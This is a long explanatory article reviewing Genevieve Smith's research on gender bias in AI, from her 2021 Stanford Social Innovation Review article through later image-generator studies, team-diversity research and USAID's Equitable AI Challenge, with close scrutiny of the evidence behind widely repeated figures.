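# Genevieve Smith on gender bias in AI, from "When Good Algorithms Go Sexist" (2021) to 2026

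## The 2021 article and its account of where gender bias comes from

An artificial intelligence (AI) system shows gender bias when its outputs are wrong more often for women or non-binary people than for men, or when it discriminates against them. Examples include voice-recognition software that mishears women more often than men, and a hiring tool that ranks women below equally able men. Genevieve Smith, a social scientist, has worked on the problem since at least 2020. She came to it from international development, after working for more than a decade on women's economic empowerment and inclusive technology at UN Women, the UN Foundation and the International Center for Research on Women. According to her Stanford University profile, *Genevieve Smith*, she completed a doctorate at Oxford in September 2025 on how AI affects women in low- and middle-income countries, and holds a research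 fellowship at Stanford until 2027. She also founded the Responsible AI Initiative at UC Berkeley's AI research lab and was a fellow at USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Dr Genevieve Smith*.

Smith first wrote on the subject for companies. She and Ishita Rustagi worked at the Center for Equity, Gender and Leadership at UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business, which publishes guidance for business leaders and keeps a list of publicly reported cases of biased AI. In 2020 they wrote a playbook, *Mitigating Bias in AI*, drawing on interviews with experts. One of the experts was the director of AI Ethics Lab, a consultancy. Its announcement, *Contribution*, repeats the playbook's commercial pitch that leaders could "unlock value responsibly and equitably" by reducing bias. Australia's science agency, CSIRO, was still directing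 organisations to the playbook in 2023, in *Implement inclusive tech governance practices*.

At the end of March 2021, Smith and Rustagi published *When Good Algorithms Go Sexist* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a magazine for people who run and fund charities and social programmes. The article presents the same diagnosis to a different readership and focuses on gender. Most of its first half explains the causes of gender bias.

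### How a system can be biased without a biased rule

These systems use machine learning. In an ordinary program, a developer writes the rules, such as refusing a loan if the applicant's income is below a set amount. In machine learning, the developer instead supplies past cases, called training data, such as ten thousand old loans with a record of which borrowers repaid. An algorithm searches those cases for patterns associated with repayment. The result, called a model, uses those patterns to score new applicants.

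Developers often cannot directly measure what they most want to know, so their models use proxies, variables that stand in for it. A lending model, for example, might use formal employment as a proxy for a stranger's ability to repay. A proxy may also carry information about gender. Where fewer women than men hold formal jobs, a model that rewards formal employment will tend to favour men, even if nobody wrote a rule about sex and the model never receives it as an input.

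### From developers to variables

Smith and Rustagi started with the people who build AI. "AI systems are biased because they are human creations," they wrote. They reported that only 22 percent of professionals in AI and data science were women, and that these women were more likely to hold lower-status jobs. The 22 percent figure was already dated in 2021. *How Algorithms Discriminate Against Women*, a 2020 student post from Rotterdam School of Management, gives the same figure and credits it to the World Economic Forum's 2018 gender gap report, so it should not be treated as current. The make-up of the profession also does not explain how any one model goes wrong, which the argument needs the data to explain.

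People without phones leave none of the records that phones generate about their owners. In 2021 Smith and Rustagi wrote that some 300 million fewer women than men used the internet on a mobile phone, and that women in low- and middle-income countries were 20 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone. Both gaps have since narrowed. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimates in *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) that women in these countries are 12 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet, down from 25 percent in 2017. That amounts to about 200 million fewer women than men online by phone. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) puts the smartphone gap at 13 percent, or around 210 million fewer women than men owning one. GSMA's figures are modelled estimates based on some 16,000 face-to-face interviews in 14 countries.

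The gender gap in mobile internet use has narrowed much more in some regions than in others. In South Asia it fell from 66 percent to 25 percent between 2017 and 2025. In Sub-Saharan Africa it fell only from 36 percent to 26 percent, and the number of women there who do not use mobile internet rose from 211 million to 226 million. GSMA also found that women who get online often face barriers to using the internet as frequently, or for as many purposes, as men. A phone dataset can therefore include a woman but contain little information about her. This matters for models that learn from phone data, such as those used by lending apps, but has little to do with American credit files.

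"When Good Algorithms Go Sexist," published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, used medicine as its example of data that people set out to collect. Smith and Rustagi wrote that researchers long took the male body as the standard, considered female bodies too complex and variable, and left females out even of animal studies of diseases that mostly affect females. They gave no figures, and their sentence "Women are missing from medical trials" overstates what is a shortage of women in trials.

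A dataset that includes women can also hide differences between women and men if nobody records gender or if analysts publish only totals. Smith and Rustagi give the example of urban datasets, few of which track gender, so infrastructure programmes seldom take account of what women need.

The hardest problem is that even complete and accurate data may record discrimination, so neither filling all of these gaps nor adding more data of the same kind will solve it. Lenders once used sex and marital status to decide who got credit. By the time they switched to measures that looked more neutral, women had shorter formal financial histories, and the lower credit limits they received became part of the data used to train later models.

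Labels are another source of distortion. Most demographic data label people as either female or male, so a model trained on them has no category for anyone else. Smith and Rustagi pointed to facial analysis tools that use only these two categories.

The remaining causes are developers' choices of training data and variables. A lender that trains a model on past credit decisions passes on whatever pattern those decisions contain, and a variable that looks like a measure of merit may penalise women. Smith and Rustagi illustrated these choices with credit cards, a face-analysis study called Gender Shades and a hiring platform called Gild. The evidence behind these examples varies widely in quality.

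### The credit cards

In 2019 Smith and her husband applied for the same credit card. Her credit score was slightly better than his and their income, expenses and debts were the same, but the company set her limit at almost half of his. That November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times the limit it gave his wife, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a large gap in his household too. Smith and Rustagi presented her case and the Apple Card story as examples of a model learning from the lower limits women received in the past.

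New York's financial regulator announced the findings of its Apple Card investigation on 23 March 2021, according to *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021), a note by the law firm Goodwin. The article came out only days later, which may be why it does not mention the findings.

For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data that no complainant had, the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints. It used regression to estimate whether women fared worse than men while holding other characteristics equal. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or as the side effect of a neutral-looking policy.

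It also explained how spouses who share their money can receive very different offers. Lenders assess each person individually, and sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card, could explain its decision about everyone who had complained to the department, but it had not given those explanations to the customers. The department criticised it for poor transparency and for making people wait six months to appeal.

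Smith's own case is the closer comparison of the two, since she gave the couple's relative credit scores, incomes and debts, but it involves only one couple. She did not report the length of each credit history or the accounts it contained, and the New York examiners found differences of this kind between spouses. Her experience shows that two people who look alike on the usual measures can get very different credit limits, but it cannot show why.

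The regression is much stronger evidence, and it counts against the claim that the Apple Card treated women worse than comparable men. But if past discrimination left women with thinner credit histories, comparing women and men with equal histories cannot detect that disadvantage. The New York State Department of Financial Services similarly said that income, assets and credit history often reflect a long history of racial and gender discrimination, and that lenders who build and test models on past lending data can perpetuate it. The investigation therefore undercuts the article's most famous example, but not the step in the argument that the example was meant to illustrate. The department also published neither the list of characteristics it held equal nor the size of any difference that remained, so outsiders cannot check how similar the compared women and men were.

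### Gild

Gild was a San Francisco start-up that scored programmers for employers. NDTV's *I was discovered by an algorithm*, a reprint of a New York Times feature, describes a database of 7 million programmers and a score built from around 300 variables, including the websites a person often visited, the language they used about particular technologies, the projects they had worked on and the ranking of their school. Gild also looked at people's contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code.

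Smith and Rustagi argued that this "social data" worked against women. Women do more unpaid care, so they have less time to spend on such sites, and some use male identities there to avoid harassment. According to the article, the algorithm therefore systematically ranked female candidates below male ones.

Smith and Rustagi inferred that last claim from the kind of data used, and cited no comparison of women's and men's scores. Others had earlier reasoned the same way, but more cautiously. The Rotterdam School of Management post retells the argument of the writer Cathy O'Neil, who noted that Gild gave credit for visiting a certain Japanese manga site and supposed that many women would avoid the site if it was male-dominated and sexist in tone. The post also quotes Caroline Criado Perez, author of *Invisible Women*, on "this potential bias", but the 2021 article leaves out the qualifier "potential".

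The premise has some support. Researchers who matched GitHub accounts to social media profiles counted about 140,000 proposed code changes by women and nearly 3 million by men, according to Live Science's *Study: Female Coders Better Than Men, But Perceived As Worse*. The researchers' paper, *Gender differences and bias in open source*, cites an earlier survey of open-source developers in which 11.2 percent were women. These figures show that women are scarce on such sites, but not that a woman in Gild's database would score lower than a man with the same skills.

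Whether missing activity lowers a candidate's score depends on how the model handles it. Barabas (2015), in *Engineering the American Dream*, a thesis based on fieldwork among recruitment-software companies, shared the worry about time: a single parent, she wrote, is unlikely to have much energy for coding after work. At the pseudonymous company she studied most closely, the score relied on public code where there was any. For candidates without it, the data scientists leaned more on schools, listed skills and past employers. An empty GitHub page therefore did not lead directly to a low score there, though the fallback favoured people whom prestigious firms had already hired. Barabas called the existing critiques of such systems "largely abstract and speculative", because companies guarded their algorithms as trade secrets. Upturn's 2018 report on hiring technology still described the tools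 that employers use to find candidates as "exceedingly difficult to study from the outside".

Gild also complicates the argument about who builds AI. Its chief scientist, Vivienne Ming, worked there from 2012 to 2014 to take bias out of hiring, according to MIT Sloan's *Facing down employment discrimination with an algorithm*. If the scores did disadvantage women, having a woman in charge of the science did not prevent it.

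### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured the error rates of three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they picked for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on a six-point skin scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. The table gives the percentage of each group that each product got wrong.

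| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Smith and Rustagi quoted error rates of 35 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Both figures are correct, but the first is for IBM's product and the second is for Face++. Each is the highest error rate for its group among the three products tested. The gap within IBM's product alone was slightly wider, at 34.7 percent against 0.3 percent.

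The photographs from Europe tended to have higher resolution than those from Africa, which alone might have produced the pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, where quality was consistent and skin tone varied. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and no one in any other group.

The cause of the gap is less certain than the gap itself. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article uses the study as an example of badly chosen training data, but the vendors had not disclosed what they trained on. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the make-up of two public collections of faces that researchers use for testing, in which 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the people had lighter skin. They thought the facial features or gendered styles of darker-skinned people might be rarer in the vendors' training data, but did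 not pursue the question further.

Smith and Rustagi also called the products facial-recognition systems. Facial recognition usually means matching a face to a particular person, which is a different task from guessing gender. Buolamwini and Gebru cite earlier research that found recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and adults under 30. Their own study did not test recognition, and they called for further work on whether the gaps they found also appear in recognition systems. Their error rates are for three products as of April and May 2017, four years before Smith and Rustagi quoted them.

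## The count of 133 biased systems and how it was repeated

In their Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Smith and Rustagi reported analysing "around 133 biased systems" dating from 1988 onwards. They found that 59 (44.2 percent) showed gender bias and 34 (25.7 percent) showed both gender and racial bias. UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, was still using these numbers in 2026, but by then they were being interpreted in a way that the tracker behind them cannot support.

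### The tracker

The tracker is a public spreadsheet. *Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, from the Berkeley Haas Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership, describes it as a companion to the 2020 playbook, meant to help business leaders find examples relevant to their work. Each entry describes a case and links to further information. Users can search by industry, the identity involved and type of source, such as a peer-reviewed article or investigative journalism. Outsiders can propose cases through an online form, and the centre reviews the proposals before adding any.

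To qualify as "biased AI", a system must produce incorrect results for certain groups, discriminatory results, or both. The tracker also includes two widely used image collections, which are not AI systems, because research had shown that algorithms trained on them reproduce their bias.

Such a list is useful to a manager who wants to know what can go wrong with hiring software. But it includes only systems in which somebody had already documented bias, so the 44 percent is the share of known cases of bias that involve gender, not the share of AI systems that are biased against women.

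Suppose a city uses 1,000 AI systems. Journalists and researchers have documented bias in ten of them, and in four of the ten the bias concerns gender. A tracker of the ten cases will show gender bias in 40 percent, whether or not the other 990 systems are biased. The true share for the city could be as low as 0.4 percent, if those 990 treat women and men equally well, or as high as 99.4 percent, if all of them are biased against women and nobody has noticed.

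The 44 percent is not a reliable estimate for biased systems in general either, because it depends on where people looked. Bias is more likely to be on the list if outsiders can test for it or journalists find it newsworthy. A centre that specialises in gender may also hear about more cases involving women. In addition, each case counts the same whether the evidence is a news report or a controlled experiment. The widely reported Apple Card case, for example, looked quite different once a regulator had examined the applications.

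The tracker's 59 reported cases, in several industries, are too many to dismiss gender bias in AI as a single company's mistake. Smith and Rustagi went further and called it "pervasive", but supporting that claim would require evidence about systems that nobody had already reported as biased.

### Six kinds of harm

Smith and Rustagi also sorted the gender-biased systems by the harm they cause. One system can cause several harms, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. The right-hand columns of the table show a check of the arithmetic.

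| Kind of harm | Share in the article (%) | Closest possible share of 59 systems (%) | Matching count out of 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quality of service | 70 | 69.5 | 82 |
| Unfair allocation of resources, information and opportunities | 61.5 | 61.0 | 72 |
| Reinforcement of stereotypes and prejudices | 28.2 | 28.8 | 33 |
| Danger to physical safety | 18.8 | 18.6 | 22 |
| Derogatory treatment or erasure of gender identities | 6.84 | 6.78 | 8 |
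| Health hazards | 3.42 | 3.39 | 4 |

Voice recognition that works less well for women is an example of poor service. The article's examples of unfair allocation include hiring software and advertising systems that push women's applications down the list. Its example of stereotyping is translation software that made "the doctor" masculine and "the nurse" feminine in Spanish, although the English words have no gender. Such software learns from online text, so later versions can learn from its translations.

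The health example is weaker. Smith and Rustagi wrote that skin cancer detection systems struggle to spot melanoma in Black people, which endangers Black women already poorly served by the health care system. This failure is serious, but the gap they describe is by race, not gender.

Poor service may rank first in the table partly because it is easy to detect. Anyone with recordings can check whether voice recognition makes more errors with women's speech than with men's. But researchers usually need private company records to show that a lender or an employer treats women unfairly.

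The article describes the six percentages as shares of the 59 gender-biased systems, but five of them match no whole number out of 59. All six match a whole number out of 117, which is also the smallest base that can produce 3.42 percent. The headline figures are slightly off too, since 59 out of 133 is 44.4 percent, not 44.2, and 34 out of 133 is 25.6 percent, not 25.7.

Smith and Rustagi may have calculated the percentages from a sheet with about two entries per system and then halved the counts. This would fit every number and explain the phrase "around 133". If the sheet had 265 entries, of which 117 involved gender and 68 involved both gender and race, the shares would round to 44.2 and 25.7 percent. Halving 265, 117 and 68 gives 132.5, 58.5 and 34, which round to the article's 133, 59 and 34. This is an inference from the printed numbers, and what the 117 entries were is unknown. The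 discrepancy makes little practical difference because it changes each share in the table by less than one percentage point.

### How the word "biased" dropped out

UN Women used the count in an explainer of 28 June 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and gender equality*. It credited the Berkeley centre, but wrote that it had "analysed 133 AI systems across different industries" and found gender bias in about 44 percent of them. The explainer left out the word "biased" before "systems", so the passage reads as if researchers had tested 133 systems and found no gender bias in more than half.

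The explainer's next topic was generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. Its example was Beyza Doğuç, an artist from Ankara, who had asked such a program for a story about a doctor and a nurse and got a male doctor and a female nurse. The result shows the same stereotype as the translation software of 2021, but the count is not evidence about the program she used. Smith and Rustagi published the count 20 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

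In March 2026, *44% of AIs contain gender bias*, an article for the magazine EVE (Donzel, 2026), called the count a "recent study" and reported that 44 percent of the sample "exhibited sexist stereotypes". This changed the figure's meaning a second time, because Smith and Rustagi had listed stereotyping as one of six harms and found it in 28.2 percent of the gender-biased systems, or about one in eight of all the systems they counted.

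UN Women used the figure again in June 2026, in a campaign ahead of two international meetings on AI in Geneva. The campaign piece *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* opens with "a study of 133 AI systems", this time without naming the centre or the year. The next sentence is about marketers who release AI-generated advertising without a human check, so a reader would naturally assume that the 133 systems were of that kind.

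Carmo's *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, published by UN News, went further, introducing the same figures with the words "Evidence suggests the problem is widespread." The count cannot support this conclusion, because a list made up entirely of biased systems cannot show how common bias is. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* (2026) credited the Berkeley centre again, but still misleadingly referred to "133 AI systems analysed" and gave no date for the research.

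The campaign also had more suitable evidence. It reported that when researchers gave language models the start of a sentence that mentioned a person's gender, about 20 percent of the completions were sexist or misogynistic. Global Government Forum attributes that research to UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. The 20 percent is a share of all the completions, including the harmless ones, so it measures how often the tested models produced such text. The Berkeley count would not have been misleading if UN Women had written that 59 of about 133 AI systems with documented bias were biased by gender.

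### Measuring bias in image generators

To measure how often AI treats women and men differently, researchers have to choose their test cases before they know the results, and then count every result. Smith co-wrote a study of this kind, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz, Smith and colleagues, 2025), four years after the article. It examined programs that turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture.

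Earlier research had mostly prompted image models for pictures of people in particular jobs. Girrbach and colleagues added everyday activities, objects and settings. They wrote 3,217 prompts that did not mention gender and had each of five models produce 200 pictures per prompt, about 3.2 million in all. The same prompt gives a different picture each time, so a single image of a man fixing a car reveals little about the model, but 190 out of 200 would be evidence of a strong tendency.

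Software then classified the people pictured as male or female by their appearance. The researchers discarded pictures without people and pictures showing people of different genders, which left 2,293,295, or about 71 percent. They calculated the proportion of male and female pictures for each prompt and grouped prompts with similar meanings to look for broader patterns.

The models tended to show women caring for or dealing with other people, and men doing technical or physical work. Household scenes followed stereotypes about who does which chores, and few women appeared in pictures of financial activities. Unlike the tracker, the study could have found that most prompts produced balanced results, so its findings are evidence of how these models usually behave.

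That evidence covers five image models as they stood in early 2025 and cannot be generalised to lending or hiring software. Because the researchers removed mixed groups, their results also leave out how the models portray women and men together, such as who leads a meeting and who takes notes. The software recognised only two genders and judged them by appearance, a kind of labelling Smith and Rustagi had criticised in 2021. This was probably hard to avoid, since the people in the pictures are not real and cannot be asked their gender.

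### Newer image models

Later tests found large differences between models. In July 2025, Contreras gave 13 commercial models the same 75 prompts about people at work (*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, 2025). Men appeared in 61 percent of the 965 pictures. The share ranged from 46.7 percent for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3 percent for Recraft V3.

A share close to half does not prove that a model is free of stereotypes, because it could get there by making every pilot a man and every nurse a woman. Contreras therefore compared three groups of jobs with the US workforce:

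| Type of job | Men in the pictures (%) | Men in the US workforce (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0 | 81.1 |
| Not strongly associated with either | 68.3 | 49.8 |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5 | 17.0 |

Contreras concluded that the models exaggerate occupational stereotypes. The averages for stereotypically male jobs support this, but in stereotypically female jobs the models showed slightly fewer women than actually do the work, so a general bias towards men describes the averages better. The method also calls for caution. Contreras works for Aymara, whose software wrote the prompts and judged the pictures, although a human reviewer agreed with 135 of the 140 judgements checked. The workforce figures came from asking four language models to look up the statistics.

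Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested whether gender bias shrinks as models improve, using four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of image models that anyone can download. They generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. The share of men was 77.0 percent in the oldest version, 77.3 and 81.0 percent in the next two, and 70.1 percent in the newest. Women made up between 1 and 18 percent of the scientists, depending on the version, compared with 48 percent in US employment statistics. Even in ten occupations they classed as historically female, 57.6 percent of the pictures showed men.

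That last result is far from the 22.5 percent in Contreras's test, which used other models and a different set of jobs. The newest version Gupta and Brown tested, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, came out in 2024, so their study is a better guide to how one family of models developed than to the image generators of late 2026. They also tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1 on five occupations, but they report 68.5 percent men in 100 pictures, which is not a whole number of pictures.

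*Beyond the Prompt* (2025) examines how six downloadable image models depict hospital staff. All six showed every nurse as a woman and most surgeons as men, but they differed on the other roles. Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL produced far more men than women, while FLUX.1-dev showed mostly women. Single words in the prompt also shifted the balance, with "corporate" producing more men and "beautiful" more women.

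The most recent commercial models in these tests differ even more from each other. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in late January 2026. The prompts mentioned no job or activity, only "a person", "a human being", "an individual" or "someone". Each model produced 1,600 pictures. Women appeared in 93.7 percent of Google's and 29.4 percent of OpenAI's.

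Averaged over both models, 61.5 percent of the pictures showed women, but neither model's own share was close to that average. The results for OpenAI's model also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, with women in 0.8 percent of the pictures for "a human being" and 72.5 percent for "someone". Balestri suggests, without testing either explanation, that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier surplus of men, while OpenAI's model may have stayed closer to the pictures it was trained on.

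## What she asked practitioners, funders and governments to do

The second half of the 2021 article is advice. Its readers are more likely to use or commission AI than to build it, so Smith and Rustagi made three recommendations for readers to follow themselves and four more for them to urge on the developers they work with. Smith and Rustagi did not ask governments to pass any laws.

### The 2021 recommendations

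Smith and Rustagi's advice to charities, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, starts with the gender data gap. They recommended "feminist data practices", an idea they drew from *Data Feminism* by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein. This means asking who holds power over a dataset, recording more than two genders, and prioritizing what local and Indigenous people know.

Their example comes from Haiti. Digital Democracy, an organisation that helps marginalised communities defend their rights through technology, worked with local groups, including the women's organisation KOFAVIV, to build a secure system for collecting data on gender-based violence. Local women could track, analyse, map and share the data themselves. The system as described doesn't use machine learning, so the example is about who controls data rather than how to fix a model.

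Smith and Rustagi also wanted gender experts to learn how AI works and to ask conference organisers for sessions on it. They compared this with impact investing, which aims for social as well as financial returns. Gender experts were largely absent from that field until workshops such as the Criterion Institute's taught them the financial concepts. Smith and Rustagi also said that before using an AI system, charities should check who built it, what data it learned from and whether it treats women worse.

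For developers, the recommendations were:

- **Diverse teams.** Make diversity a priority for the leadership and change hiring and promotion policies to support it.
- **Documentation and audits.** Write a datasheet, which records where a dataset came from and whom it covers, and a model card, which records what a model is for and how well it performs. Then audit the model by gender.
- **Participatory design.** Involve women and non-binary people in developing the system, as designers of off-grid energy and cleaner cooking stoves had done with their users.
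- **Governance.** Put women on AI ethics boards and write gender equity into the organisation's AI principles.

An audit by gender can be simple. A lender could take past borrowers who repaid and count how many of the women and how many of the men its model would have refused. If it would have refused 20 of every 100 of these women and 10 of every 100 of these men, it makes this mistake twice as often with women. But Smith and Rustagi did not say how large a gap should stop a launch, or who should have the power to stop it. Similarly, a datasheet can show that a dataset contains few women, but it does not correct the shortage.

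### Do diverse teams reduce bias?

To support the recommendation on teams, Smith and Rustagi wrote that a "recent study", which they did not name in the text, had shown that diverse demographic groups are better at decreasing algorithmic bias. The description best fits *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), which reported an experiment with a narrower finding.

About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them from a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers, each built an algorithm to predict people's maths performance from the kind of biographical information found on a job application. The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The first received training data that was not a fair sample of the population, and the second received data without this flaw. The third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The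 fourth received the same data and reminder, along with a plain-language paper on how to correct for the flaw. The researchers then checked 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people against their real test scores. They also had the algorithms score pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias. They found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code than other engineers. But two men's algorithms were more likely to make the same errors than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair gave better results than averaging those of two men's algorithms.

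The averaging works because different errors partly cancel out. If one algorithm overestimates someone's score by 10 points and another underestimates it by 6, their average is only 2 points too high. But if both underrate women by 5 points, the average does too. Averaging can therefore improve accuracy without reducing bias against women. Each engineer worked alone, and the researchers combined the algorithms afterwards, so the experiment did not test what happens when women and men design a system together.

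VentureBeat corrected the headline and text of its report on the study because it had misinterpreted the findings. If this is the study Smith and Rustagi meant, their sentence overstates the findings too.

Later research has not filled the gap. Park surveyed AI professionals in Silicon Valley for *Algorithmic Bias, Marketplaces, and Diversity Regulation* (2024) and found that demographic diversity alone made no significant difference to the bias they reported, while diversity of values was associated with less reported bias. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes interviewed 25 professionals at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees described diverse teams as better at spotting bias, but the researchers did not measure bias in what the teams built.

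Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, observed people working together, but compared pairs by sexual orientation, not gender. Twenty-seven pairs of students ranked possible features of a bank's AI lending system, 16 of which the researchers had classed as either good or risky for fairness. Pairs with at least one LGBTQ member made 6.92 fair decisions on average, against 6.50 for the other pairs. They rejected more of the risky features but gave top priority to fewer of the good ones. Because there were so few pairs, the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

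The evidence that better training data removes bias from a model is much stronger than the evidence that hiring more women does. There are other reasons to hire more women, including fair access to well-paid work.

### USAID's Equitable AI Challenge

About three years after the 2021 article, Smith wrote in a follow-up for the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the article had "helped inform" USAID's planning of its first grant scheme for AI in international development. USAID launched this scheme, the Equitable AI Challenge, in autumn 2021, so the timing fits. *Introducing Winners of USAID's Equitable AI Challenge*, published by Digital Frontiers, the programme that ran the challenge for USAID, links it to USAID's digital strategy, USAID's AI action plan and the national gender strategy, but does not mention the article.

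Digital Frontiers' *The Equitable AI Newsletter* (2023) includes the article in a list of "must-see" reading for the professional network that grew out of the challenge. By then Smith was USAID's Gender and AI Fellow and was giving talks to that network. The list confirms that the people running the programme valued the article, but Smith's own account is the only direct evidence that it influenced the challenge's design.

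USAID invited 28 semi-finalists to a three-week online workshop in early 2022. Digital Frontiers reported four awards that April, but AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary, later said it was one of five winners. AidData's grant was $133,000.

Smith mentions five completed projects in her follow-up but describes only four: a health chatbot in Nigeria, a school dropout alert in Mexico, household wealth estimates in Ghana, and a credit-scoring experiment with RappiCard in Mexico. The fifth was the Center for Financial Inclusion's guide for impact investors, based on interviews with investors and a review of existing tools and checklists.

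### What the projects learned

In Nigeria, the University of Lagos and the company Nivi wanted a health chatbot to respond better to women's and men's different needs. They collected more data, but at first it contained too many single men, married women and city dwellers. A dataset can include many women and still miss unmarried or rural women. The team also found that some users gave the chatbot a different gender from the one on their Facebook account. Smith suggested that some of these users might be transgender or non-binary, or that relatives might be sharing a phone or an account.

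The Mexican project examined an early alert system in the state of Guanajuato that predicts which students are at risk of leaving school, so that schools can help them. About 40,000 students leave school there each year, according to Itad (2023), the consultancy that led the work. Smith reported that the team had found a "four percent gender bias". By Itad's explanation, this means the system would have failed to identify four in every 100 at-risk girls, who would then have gone without help. Any prediction system misses some students, so judging how far this is a gender gap also requires the figure for boys.

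Smith's example of the cause is less convincing. She wrote that a model using attendance might penalise girls who miss school during their periods. But in a system that treats absence as a warning sign, extra absences would tend to raise a girl's risk score. That could produce false alarms, but the reported problem was that the system overlooked girls at risk. Her other lesson from Guanajuato concerned a problem that a fairer model would not have solved. Teachers received the predictions without knowing how to question them or what to do with them.

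The Ghana project produced the most detailed results. Governments and aid agencies use estimates of household wealth to decide where to send help, but most countries run the necessary surveys only a few times a decade. Researchers fill the gaps with models that predict wealth from satellite and map data, such as how brightly an area is lit at night. In *Equitable AI*, Goodman, Nolan and colleagues (2025) used a 2014 survey to train one set of models on households headed by men and another on those headed by women.

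They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in wealth between survey areas that a model accounts for. The models for male-headed households reached 0.85 and those for female-headed households 0.75. Only a third of the surveyed households had a female head. When the researchers randomly removed male-headed households until the numbers were equal, the gap shrank by about half. They could not establish what caused the rest, but thought the design of the survey might explain much of it. They recommended surveying more female-headed households.

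The survey recorded the gender of each household's head, although Smith wrote that its data did not include gender information. *Evaluating Gender Bias in AI Applications Using Household Survey Data* (Goodman, Nolan and colleagues, 2023) explained that the survey recorded possessions for the household as a whole. A woman who owns almost nothing but lives in a prosperous man's household therefore counts as prosperous, and even a perfectly accurate model of household wealth would not show her poverty. With advice from its partner, the Ghana Center for Democratic Development, the team tried classifying households by who usually controls particular possessions, but found this imprecise too.

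### How Smith's advice changed

Much of the advice in the follow-up repeats that of 2021, including representative data, audits and model cards. But the Stanford Social Innovation Review follow-up is more specific about who should take part and more cautious about collecting data. Smith told development practitioners to:

- build representative datasets with local organisations, protect people's privacy and safety, and let people state their own gender;
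- hire team members from the places where a tool will operate, and involve its intended users in design and testing;
- track gender in algorithms and control for it, since a model's developers may not notice how its variables reflect gender;
- explain the system to the people who have to act on its results, and train them to use it;
- assess risks, then keep checking who uses the tool and what effects it has.

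She also warned that existing auditing software is not enough, because it was mostly designed in and for Western countries and focuses on technical kinds of bias. For example, an audit of the Guanajuato model's error rates would not have revealed that teachers were unsure how to use its predictions.

The larger change is her advice to funders, to whom the 2021 article gave no separate recommendations. Smith wanted them to pay for data collection that communities control, risk assessments and tracking of a tool's effects after launch. She also asked them to invest in "equitable processes" rather than a particular tool. A funder following this advice might pay women in a district to identify their main problem in getting health care and help design a response, without deciding in advance that the response will be a chatbot.

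This fits her warning against "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology alone can solve social problems. In 2021 Smith and Rustagi had mostly asked how to make AI better for women. Smith now told funders to be open to solutions without technology, and recalled the unused equipment that earlier development projects had left to rust. In an interview for Dimagi's podcast episode *Responsible AI in Global Health*, she said the first question should be whether AI is the best way to solve the problem.

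The four projects Smith described support parts of this advice. The Nigerian team needed to look beyond the total number of women in its data, and the Mexican teachers needed training. The projects offer less support for funding processes over tools, because none compared a system designed with its users against one designed without them. A process that gives people a say can still produce a tool that does not work, so a funder would need to check both the process and the tool.

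### Science or ideology?

The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025. The five projects had already finished, but the closure removed the agency that could have paid for a second round. Digital Frontiers describes the professional network in the past tense. USAID had also funded the household surveys that the Ghana models depend on. In the Dimagi interview, Smith said that as funders disappeared and enthusiasm for AI spread, development organisations risked using AI simply because they could.

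By then she was also defending the research itself. In January 2025 President Trump had signed an executive order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology then told scientists working with the government's AI Safety Institute to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It also removed "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from the skills it expected of them.

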